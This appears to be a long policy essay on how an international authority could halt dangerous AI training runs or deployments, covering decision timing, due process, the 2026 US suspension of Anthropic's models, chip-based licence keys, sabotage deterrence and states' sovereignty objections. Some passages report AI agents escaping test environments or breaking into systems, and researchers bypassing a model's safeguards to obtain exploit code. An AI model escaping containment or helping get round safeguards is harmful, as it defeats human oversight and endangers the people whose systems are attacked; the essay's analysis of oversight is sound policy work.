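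The drafts also differ on what happens when approval is late. The earlier draft would let a developer begin a mid-sized run if the agency missed its deadline without asking for more time. The later draft would make the developer wait for two signatures, so a slow or hostile inspector could hold up harmless work. The later rule is much safer if the main fear is that a dangerous run will start without approval.

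The earlier draft lets "the agency" pause a run without specifying whether its staff or its council would decide. Under either draft, the director-general might also be able to stop a run indirectly, by lowering the compute limit below the run's planned size. The run would then be a violation for 30 days. It is unclear whether the United States or China could veto such a change immediately under the later agreement.

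Miotti's draft has no voting rule for stop orders because it relies on national emergency plans to stop projects (Article IV) and leaves the agency to later negotiations (Article VI). A willing government could use its plan to stop a project quickly. If a government denied that a run was dangerous, Article XII would have the countries settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means, so the others could only keep talking or report the developer to the Security Council.

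### Whether there is enough time

A stop order can prevent harm only if:

detection time + decision time + compliance time < time until the harm

Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and would produce a dangerous model at the end. Inspectors discover the problem on day 30, and the developer needs a day to shut the run down safely. The authority then has just under 59 days to decide.

The authority could use the deadlines in Scher and colleagues' agreement, which would give the accused government 5 days to explain itself and 1 day to let inspectors in. If the inspectors then needed 10 days for tests and the council took 2 days to vote, the decision would take 18 days in all. The table compares this with the 49 days the IAEA needed to reach its finding on North Korea, and with an AI agent that does its damage within 3 days.

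| Hypothetical case | Detection | Decision | Compliance | Total | Time until harm | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run, fast council | 30 days | 18 days | 1 day | 49 days | 90 days | Yes |
| Training run, IAEA's pace | 30 days | 49 days | 1 day | 80 days | 90 days | Yes |
| The same, found later | 45 days | 49 days | 1 day | 95 days | 90 days | No |
| Escaped agent, fast council | 12 hours | 18 days | 6 hours | 18.75 days | 3 days | No |
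| Escaped agent, director alone | 12 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | 1 day | 3 days | Yes |

A training run therefore leaves time for a council to act, if inspectors find it early. But a half-trained model may already be dangerous. If the model in the example became dangerous on day 60, the fast council would still act in time, but a council moving at the IAEA's pace would be too late.

An agent incident would be over before the time allowed just for an explanation ran out. Only the developer, its government or a director with emergency powers could act soon enough. The pause power in both drafts covers training runs, so it would not clearly apply to a finished agent. The closest provision in the earlier draft is Article VII, which requires switching off AI computers whose use inspectors can't verify.

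Slow decisions also increase the risk that governments will act on their own. Article XII of both drafts lets them sabotage or attack a dangerous project as a last resort, and a member might bomb the data centre if the council took seven weeks to rule. Scher and colleagues set deadlines in "hours and days" in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling first.

### Whether a stop is worth its cost

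An authority that acts quickly will sometimes be wrong. A simple rule for weighing the two possible mistakes is to stop a project if:

pL > C

Here p is the probability that the project causes a disaster that stopping it would prevent, L is the loss from that disaster, and C is the cost of stopping. Suppose two officials agree that L is $10 trillion and C is $2 billion (both figures are invented). They should then stop the project if p is greater than 1 in 5,000, so they could still reach opposite decisions if they disagree about p.

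| | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| pL | $100 million | $100 billion |
| C | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Decision | Continue | Stop |

Both officials have done the arithmetic correctly. They can't settle the argument by counting past disasters, because no AI project has caused one on this scale. A better test could help settle it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes the researcher Righetti's suggestion to design tests that would persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether an AI system could help non-experts make a biological weapon. But a careful trial could take longer than the authority has to decide.

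The size of the loss, L, is no easier to agree on. Some people would put no limit on the loss from a disaster that could kill everybody, so for them even a tiny probability p would justify stopping a project. Others would refuse to shut down a useful industry over a risk that nobody can measure.

C depends on the country. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the mistakes a government could make when deciding whether to sign a treaty against superintelligence. If it wrongly refuses, humans go extinct. If it wrongly halts, it may lose economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and fall behind countries that stay outside the treaty. An American official would count losing a lead over China as a harm, while a Chinese official might count it as a gain, so they could agree on p and L and still vote differently.

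Governments could agree on a maximum risk beforehand, so the council wouldn't have to argue about L and C in each case. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* suggests letting developers continue if they can show that the risk of losing control is below about 0.002% a year, which it gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. If losing control would cause a loss of $10 trillion, that limit would allow an expected loss of $200 million a year. However, engineers have decades of experience with reactors, while nobody can measure the risk from a new AI model to a thousandth of a percent.

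Finke discusses a similar problem, how to decide when a limit on AI development can be relaxed. A council of experts could estimate the probability of catastrophe, but governments might weigh unemployment or rogue AI differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious. They might also see the experts' power as a loss of sovereignty and refuse to join. He suggests the experts could judge narrower technical questions instead. For a stop order, they could report whether a model had escaped its test environment and how often it had tried, and leave politicians to decide how much risk to accept.

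### A short stop, then a full hearing

Officials can agree more easily on a short stop because it costs much less. If a project rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, two idle weeks cost about $67 million. In the example above, even the first official's pL of $100 million is higher than that. Both officials should therefore support a two-week stop, as long as a hearing in that time would find the danger if it exists.

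The authority could stop a project in two stages. The director would order a stop of up to 14 days, which the council could cancel only by a three-quarters vote. During the stop, a panel would hear the developer and its government, and the order would lapse unless a majority of the council voted to extend it. American judges can similarly issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless they extend it.

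The developer would need to know immediately what it had to stop and why. Article 94 of the EU's AI Act, which refers to the EU's general product rules, normally gives a developer at least ten working days to respond before the European Commission acts. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

The developer must also be able to challenge the evidence. This is difficult if the evidence comes from spies, but withholding it can make the order unenforceable. In 2001 the Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets. The European Court of Justice annulled his freeze in 2008 because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a fair chance to answer it. The Security Council created an ombudsperson the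 following year to review such cases. An AI authority could let lawyers with security clearance examine secret evidence on the developer's behalf.

An appeal should go to judges who had no part in the original decision. The stop should normally stay in force during the appeal, or a developer could finish its run before the judges ruled. If the judges found the order unjustified, compensating the developer would be fair and would make governments more willing to accept quick decisions. American courts usually require a party that asks for a temporary order to put up money to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong.

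Full compensation could also deter the authority from acting, because a delayed developer might claim billions in lost sales as well as the cost of idle chips. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two French electrical companies, Schneider and Legrand, and a court later annulled the decision. Schneider claimed about €1.7 billion, but the courts allowed only the cost of taking part in the reopened review. An AI authority could reasonably pay for idle computers and staff but not for lost profits.

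The AI treaty drafts contain few of these protections.

| Protection | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and a chance to reply | Governments only (Art. XI) | Governments only (Art. XI) | None |
| Written reasons | For sabotage or attacks (Art. XII), not for pauses | For sabotage or attacks (Art. XII(6)), not for pauses | None |
| Access to the evidence | Members get enough to judge a violation (Art. IV) | The United States and China get all of it (Art. X(4)) | None |
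| Time limit on a pause | None | None | None |
| Appeal | Only against slow approvals (Art. IV) | None in the articles on training and disputes | None |
| Compensation | None | None in the articles on training and disputes | None |

Both drafts that allow a pause let it last until the authority considers the run safe. If the authority paused a run by mistake, the laboratory would have to ask its government to complain, and the run would stay paused in the meantime.

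## How a stop order would take effect

After an authority votes to stop a project, somebody still has to switch it off. This takes only hours if the developer and its government cooperate. If the government refuses, other countries have to pressure it, and the strongest kinds of pressure could start a war.

### What the engineers would switch off

A stop order can cover four things, and an order that covered only one could leave most of the danger in place.

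| What stops | What the staff do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Save the model's parameters and take the chips off the job | A partly trained model that they can train further later |
| Changes to the weights | Lock the file so that nobody can train, copy or move it | A model that people can still use |
| Tool access | Cut the model off from the internet and other programs | A model that can still answer questions |
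| Deployment | Close the service to customers | The weights, and the company's own use of the model |

Developers save a model's weights regularly during training so that a crash doesn't destroy months of work. After a stop, they can continue from the last saved copy, which makes a short stop much less disruptive. But a dishonest developer could also take that copy to another data centre and continue training there. An order to end a training run should therefore also freeze the saved weights.

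OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how much work can go on during a stop. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI mainly cut tool access. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff secured the research environments and expanded monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it published *Path to Astra*. In a broader pause in September, OpenAI halted both training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

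An authority could reasonably copy the August pause if the problem was weak containment, because staff can use small runs to check that the repairs work. If the model itself was dangerous, small runs could make it more dangerous, so the order would have to cover them too.

These pauses were also voluntary. OpenAI told the White House about the delay to Astra on its own initiative, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, or not start one at all. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but Axios notes that it rolled back that promise in February 2026.

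### How the US government shut down two models

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 was compulsory. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer networks.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended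 access for everyone, including Americans.

Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

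Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce had cited two legal grounds, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The first was a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, which is an odd basis for shutting out civilians in countries such as Denmark. The second was a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

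It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A customer sends a question to the company's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the model. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could argue that foreign laboratories can use a model's answers to train their own models, a method called distillation. That argument is weak, according to the Harvard Law Review, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished software, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

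Commerce's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that this could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

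Anthropic said the flaws were minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that every model it tested could produce the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the shutdown removed very little danger, because attackers could have used another model. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government has not published its evidence. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that every AI model will have flaws that need fixing, so a government that reacted this way each time would constantly be shutting models down.

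The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. In his letter ending the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

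### Who could review the order

Almost nobody reviewed the directive. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review export licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that issued the directive, told Congress that it did not require their review (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had assessed the risk itself.

The courts might not have helped either. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), a case about computer files for 3D-printed guns, the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had in effect barred courts from reviewing Commerce's decisions under the export control law. This federal appeals court covers California, where Anthropic is based, but its rulings don't bind judges in Washington, DC. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, sued there on 23 June to have the order cancelled, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the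 case once access returned, according to its law firm's post *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit did not settle whether the order was lawful.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes a law that would put the burden of proof on the government. A restriction could stay in force only with an independently confirmed finding and a written decision. It would lapse if deadlines were missed, and courts would review the result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky.

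### What an international authority could learn from it

The US government stopped a deployed model worldwide without sending officers. This worked because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or that its cloud partners ran for it, and because Anthropic obeyed. The company had strong reasons to obey, since a wilful breach of the export control law can bring up to 20 years in prison. An international authority could not itself threaten people with prison under US law, but it could ask the US government to do so on its behalf.

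Even this order left training alone, so Anthropic's American staff could apparently have gone on improving the models.

The order also shut out millions of people it did not name. An international order to cut off users in one country could do the same, because people can disguise their location. Before issuing a narrow order, the authority should ask the developer whether it can comply without a complete shutdown.

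Issuing one order can also make companies more likely to comply with later requests. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". By the end of June, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. An international authority might likewise need to issue few more stop orders once its members had enforced the first.

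We can't learn much from this about a government that doesn't want to stop. In June the government wanted the shutdown, and the company wanted to stay on good terms with the government. The most difficult order would be one that both the government and the company opposed.

### Pressure on a government that refuses

Other countries would have several ways to respond, from mild to extreme.

| Step | Who acts | Main weakness |
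|---|---|---|
| Court orders and police | The developer's own government | It has to want the project stopped |
| Loss of benefits | The authority and its members | A country that needs little from the others loses little |
| Sanctions and visa bans | Member governments | They take months or years to hurt |
| Withheld chips | Countries that make chips or the machines for them | The laboratory keeps the chips it has |
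| Jointly held keys | Governments that hold a key | Nobody has built such a system for AI chips |
| Sabotage or attack | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | The other side may retaliate |

Scher and colleagues would use most of these steps. Their proposed agreement would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which would give a hesitant government something to lose. They list sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and the inputs needed to make them as measures against governments that stay out or break the rules. They would also have members disrupt the development of superintelligence "if needed".

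Withholding chips works well against a country that is still acquiring them. A government that has 1,000 chips and needs 100,000 can't easily make the rest itself, because very few companies can produce advanced chips. But an embargo does little to stop a training run already under way. A laboratory that needs two more months to finish can keep using the 100,000 chips it already has.

Cutting off the supply of chips would be hard to use against the United States. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, using machines that only a Dutch company makes. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off American laboratories, but both depend on the United States for their defence.

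Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in almost every other country, or hold back those that refused. That seems plausible for a medium-sized country that buys its chips abroad. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the other could impose sanctions, restart its own projects or attack, but the smaller members could do very little.

### Keys that several governments hold

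Governments could avoid some of this trouble by building the stop into the chips. Finke describes other researchers' idea that members of an agreement jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them can halt development by withholding its key.

Chips could be designed to run only while they had a valid digital licence, and each licence could need signatures from several governments. When its licence expired, a chip would check for a new one and shut down if it didn't find one, so nobody would have to send inspectors or impose sanctions to enforce a stop order.

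If five governments hold keys and every licence needs m signatures, the chips stop when 6 - m governments refuse to sign. With m = 5, a single government can stop them, but it could also shut down a hospital's computers in another country during an unrelated dispute. With m = 3, three governments have to refuse, so a government that broke the agreement could keep its chips running if two allies also signed.

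The length of the licence also matters. In the earlier example, 1,000 chips could reach MIRI's limit in 29 days, so a government that began on the first day of a 30-day licence could finish before the licence expired. A one-day licence would prevent this, but a fault in the signing system could then shut down data centres worldwide within a day.

A government would also possess the chips and could try to remove the lock. It might succeed, because researchers have often broken hardware security. Older chips would have no lock.

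Finke hopes that governments will build such systems, but plans for the case where they don't. Little besides reputation would then keep a great power to its promises, he thinks. Governments usually care about their reputation because they want other countries to trade with them. Finke doubts that this will still hold once only some countries have advanced AI, because those countries may have less to gain from trade.

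### When breaking the agreement pays

A government that cares only about gains and losses will break the agreement if:

G > dP

Here G is what a government gains from the violation, d is the chance that inspectors detect it, and P is the cost of the penalty. Suppose a secret training run is worth $20 billion to the government and the penalty would cost it $50 billion. If the chance of detection is 30%, the expected penalty is $15 billion, so the government can expect to gain by cheating. If better inspections raise the chance to 50%, the expected penalty rises to $25 billion and the government can expect to lose by cheating.

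This assumes that the government keeps its gain even when inspectors catch it. If they catch it early enough to stop the run, it gains nothing in those cases, and cheating pays only if:

(1 - d)G > dP

At 30%, the left side is now $14 billion and the right side is still $15 billion, so the government should keep the agreement. The only change is that somebody stops the run in time, since the quality of the inspectors and the size of the penalty are the same as before.

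The penalty stops being an effective deterrent if a government expects a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody could resist it afterwards. If the government values that advantage at $10 trillion and the penalty is still $50 billion, the chance of catching and stopping the run would have to be above 99.5% to deter it. No proposed verification system could be relied on to achieve that. A larger penalty would not help much, because a government that expected to win would doubt that anyone could collect it.

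A government that suspects its rival of cheating may also start a secret project for fear of losing, even if it would prefer that neither side had one.

But G can also be negative. If a country's leaders believe, as MIRI does, that superintelligence would kill everyone, including themselves, they have no reason to build it, even without the threat of sanctions. Persuading them of this would work far better than any sanction, but the evidence would have to be much stronger than it is now.

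### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can deter such a government by threatening the project itself. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a Californian nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. Under their proposal, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded, and states that know this should see no point in trying.

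A rival state would start by spying on the project. Its hackers might then secretly damage a training run so that it produced a worse model. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in roughly this position, whether or not they have agreed to it. In the formula, MAIM raises the chance that somebody stops the run, and only that chance can deter a government that expects a decisive advantage.

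The name comes from mutual assured destruction, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that a nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but a dangerous training run can easily be mistaken for a harmless one. A rival would have to strike before the model was finished, when it had the least evidence of what the model could do, so it could easily attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

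Bombing a data centre could also start a war. If China bombed one in Texas, an American president would be under enormous pressure to hit back, and both countries have nuclear weapons. That risk may make the threat of bombing hard to believe, and a government that doubted it might continue its project. A government that believed the threat might hide its computers underground and work faster.

Supporters of MAIM have reasonable replies. A rival would begin with secret sabotage, which the victim may not notice or may choose to ignore. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to explain in advance which projects would provoke one. A government that feared its enemy was about to gain total dominance would be tempted to attack anyway, and agreed warnings would at least make that less chaotic.

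Stuxnet, the best-known case of secret sabotage, supports both sides. This computer worm, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without causing a war. But Iran kept enriching uranium, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites 15 years later.

MAIM does not need an international authority, but one could make it less dangerous. Neutral inspectors could assure a nervous rival that a training run was within the limits, which might prevent an attack. But their register of data centres would also be a list of targets, and a government that feared an attack would be reluctant to help compile it. Sabotage might delay a dangerous project by a few months, but it is far too risky to be the normal way to enforce a stop order.

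### Why a late order may fail

Closing the service in June ended everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because customers never had the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter would have achieved very little.

An employee could also copy the weights after hearing that an order was coming. A two-terabyte file, the size of the trillion-parameter model described earlier, takes about 27 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. In the 90 minutes that Anthropic had to comply, an employee with access to the weights could have sent three copies abroad.

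The authority would then have to find every copy, including any that the recipients had made. Suppose there were ten copies, and the authority had a 95% chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of deleting all ten would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 50 copies it would be about 8%, and anyone who still had a copy could make more.

Distillation creates another problem because it doesn't require a model's weights. A rival laboratory that has collected millions of the model's answers can keep training on them after that model goes offline.

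A late order can still reduce the harm. Many people who would misuse a model through a website don't have the equipment to run it themselves, and cutting off the largest data centres limits how many copies can run at once. But a late order only slows down a determined group that has its own copy and a few good chips. To prevent that group from getting the model, the authority would have to stop training before the model became dangerous, or keep the weights from leaving the building.

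## Sovereignty: why states refuse, and what might bring them in

If a stop order has to come before a model becomes dangerous, governments must promise to obey it before they know which of their companies it will affect. The US government refuses to make any such promise. China's diplomats call for global rules, but they describe something much weaker than an outside body that could close a Chinese laboratory.

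### What governments told the UN in September 2026

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to Arab News, he said the United States led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, though the Justice Department would watch the technology closely. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he also dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all".

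The next day France, which was chairing the UN Security Council, brought ministers together for the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France brought the subject there because AI gives more people the expertise for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. That reason would help the Council find a threat to the peace, which would legally allow it to use Chapter VII.

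Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated Trump's rejection. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, instead asked for a global system of governance as soon as possible, according to a Politico report relayed by the Russian news site CNews. But he wanted it based on consensus, and a strict consensus rule would let China block any order against its own laboratories. He also said that every country has the right to choose its own AI products, Yicai reports.

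A week earlier, China's foreign ministry had called the UN the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. China has also promoted a body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. As China described it then, the organisation would help countries share AI technology and coordinate their rules and standards, which would put it on rung 2 of the ladder at most.

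Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted rigorous testing and enough access for governments to see what AI companies are doing, and promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom and said the international community must now regulate it (Financial Express, *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*). Neither minister asked for a body that could issue stop orders.

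Russia also has a veto in the Security Council, and its diplomats have mostly talked about military AI and the balance of power. At a Council debate in December 2024, Russia warned against imposing Western-led rules, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. In November 2026 its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Council that the UN Charter and the responsibility of states were as relevant as ever, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*. TASS reports that he has also said Russia sees no convincing grounds for extra limits on military AI.

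The September meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of AI development, as RMF24 reported in *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. States refuse because of four different objections, and answering one may not address the others.

### Self-government

Kratsios made the democratic objection to the Council: "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf." He advised other governments to do the same for their own people. Voters who can remove a president for shutting down a useful industry have no such power over the director-general of an international agency. A stop order also intrudes more than most treaty duties because it would name one company, perhaps years after the legislature approved the treaty, and the country's own representatives might have voted against the order.

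The Trump administration also has its own idea of sovereignty. In New Delhi in February, Kratsios argued that a country has real sovereignty over AI when it has the best technology available and its people benefit from it, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. On this view, the technology can come from any country, and an outside regulator can only hinder sovereignty.

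The best reply is that AI can harm people in other countries, who have no vote on how it is developed. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* gives the example of a pandemic caused by a bioweapon that somebody abroad made with AI's help. Americans have no vote on what a Chinese laboratory trains, and Australians had no vote on the OpenAI agent that got into their Medicare statistics portal. If people should have a say over what endangers them, some decisions about AI have to be made internationally.

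A government also uses its sovereignty when it signs a treaty. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's world court, held that Germany had to let a ship through the Kiel Canal because it had promised by treaty to keep the canal open. The judges called the right to make such promises "an attribute of State sovereignty". Germany might not have seen this promise as an exercise of sovereignty, since it had made it after losing a war.

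This reply only works for dangers that cross borders. It would not justify an international order to stop a model that put people out of work in its own country, so an authority would be much easier to defend if its treaty covered a few specific dangers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar suggestion to the Council, proposing to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

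### Security

Governments worry that inspectors will learn their secrets, and that restraint will help their rivals. The second worry is harder to answer. The United States would find it hard to hide a large violation, because American laboratories are exposed to journalists and courts, and their employees change jobs often. A Chinese project might be easier to hide, so the same treaty could hold the United States back more than China, even if inspectors treated both equally.

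Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument on CNBC in November, saying that AI attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). The July break-in doesn't fit his description, because the attacking agents were OpenAI's. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

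Racing also endangers national security. Nonzero argues that as the race nears its end, the country in second place has a growing reason to cripple the leader's projects, with weapons if necessary. Some people who want American dominance accept part of this. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a congressional committee that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that a treaty might be needed (Beall, 2025). In the same testimony, he called for deregulation and faster deployment, so he evidently saw no contradiction between competing hard and agreeing on limits.

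Better verification would address much of the security objection, but most of the technical methods for it are not ready. Until they are, a government that signs has to accept either very intrusive inspections or a real chance that its rival is cheating.

### Unequal burden

A cap on AI development could also freeze the current ranking of states. The leaders would keep the models and chips they already have, while all other states would agree to stay behind. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty for this reason and later built its own nuclear weapons.

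Fu Cong told the Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). China is an odd country to speak for those left behind, because a freeze would protect its second place as well as America's first. But the complaint is widespread. In November, António Guterres said that developing countries had had little influence over technologies that will shape their economies (Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*).

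India has recently been ranked this way. Kratsios reminded his audience in New Delhi that the previous US administration's AI export rules had put India in a "second tier" until Trump repealed them. He was promoting American exports, but an Indian official could conclude that if one government's list can limit India's access to chips, a permanent international list could be worse.

How unfair a cap would be depends on where negotiators set it. A limit just above today's largest training runs would restrict only a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, and would not stop a country like Kenya from doing anything it can do now. MIRI's proposed ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, well below what the leading companies have already used. A latecomer therefore could not build the kind of models that American companies have sold for years, though it could still use existing ones.

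The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by giving developing countries about ten more years to phase out the main chemicals. In 1990, members also agreed on a fund to help these countries pay for the phase-out. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. An AI treaty could include a similar fund, but not the extra time, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if a poorer country trains it ten years later. Latecomers would need a different incentive, such as cheap access to the models they had agreed not to build.

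### Competence

"You cannot govern technology you do not understand," Kratsios told the Council. Frontier laboratories employ many of the people who understand these models best, and pay them far more than any UN agency could. So an authority's staff might depend on explanations from the companies they were judging, and their rules might lag behind the newest models. Governments might also fill the authority's jobs by nationality instead of skill.

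But national governments have a limited understanding of AI too. In June the US government shut down two Anthropic models over a flaw that, according to Anthropic, much weaker models also had. Developers don't fully understand their own models either. OpenAI's staff, for example, did not foresee the July break-in. If limited understanding ruled out governing a technology, the US government could not regulate AI, and it would be hard to justify letting companies build it.

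Kratsios's remedy was for governments to build expertise at home and share good practice. That would help an authority too, since it could borrow engineers from national testing institutes, much as the IAEA recruits people from national nuclear industries. Some decisions also need less expertise. For example, inspectors can establish that a model has broken out of its test environment without knowing how the model works.

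The competence objection is therefore a good reason not to let a small office of diplomats issue stop orders. It is the easiest of the four objections to fix with money. Fixing the security objection requires new technology as well as money, and fixing the other two requires governments to change what they want.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping have met often in 2026 and regularly discuss AI. After their Washington summit in September, the White House said in a fact sheet that the two countries had committed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China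 AI safety talks*. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese statement still used "AI".

The channel could be very useful after an incident like the July break-in. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz notes that it is not clear which kinds of incident would justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other.

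Bessent described the dialogue's aims in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November, a week before he travelled to China. He said the United States wants to "de-risk, not to decouple" (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings. He also warned against illusions, because the countries' interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

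Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved when AI makes military decisions, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

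| Subject | Source | In writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | September summit | Yes, in both governments' statements |
| Channel for AI incidents | September summit | Yes, but without a clear definition of an incident |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Only as something the US expects |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | No |

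The verbal agreement is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the White House put the 2024 agreement in writing, so it is easier to hold the two governments to it.

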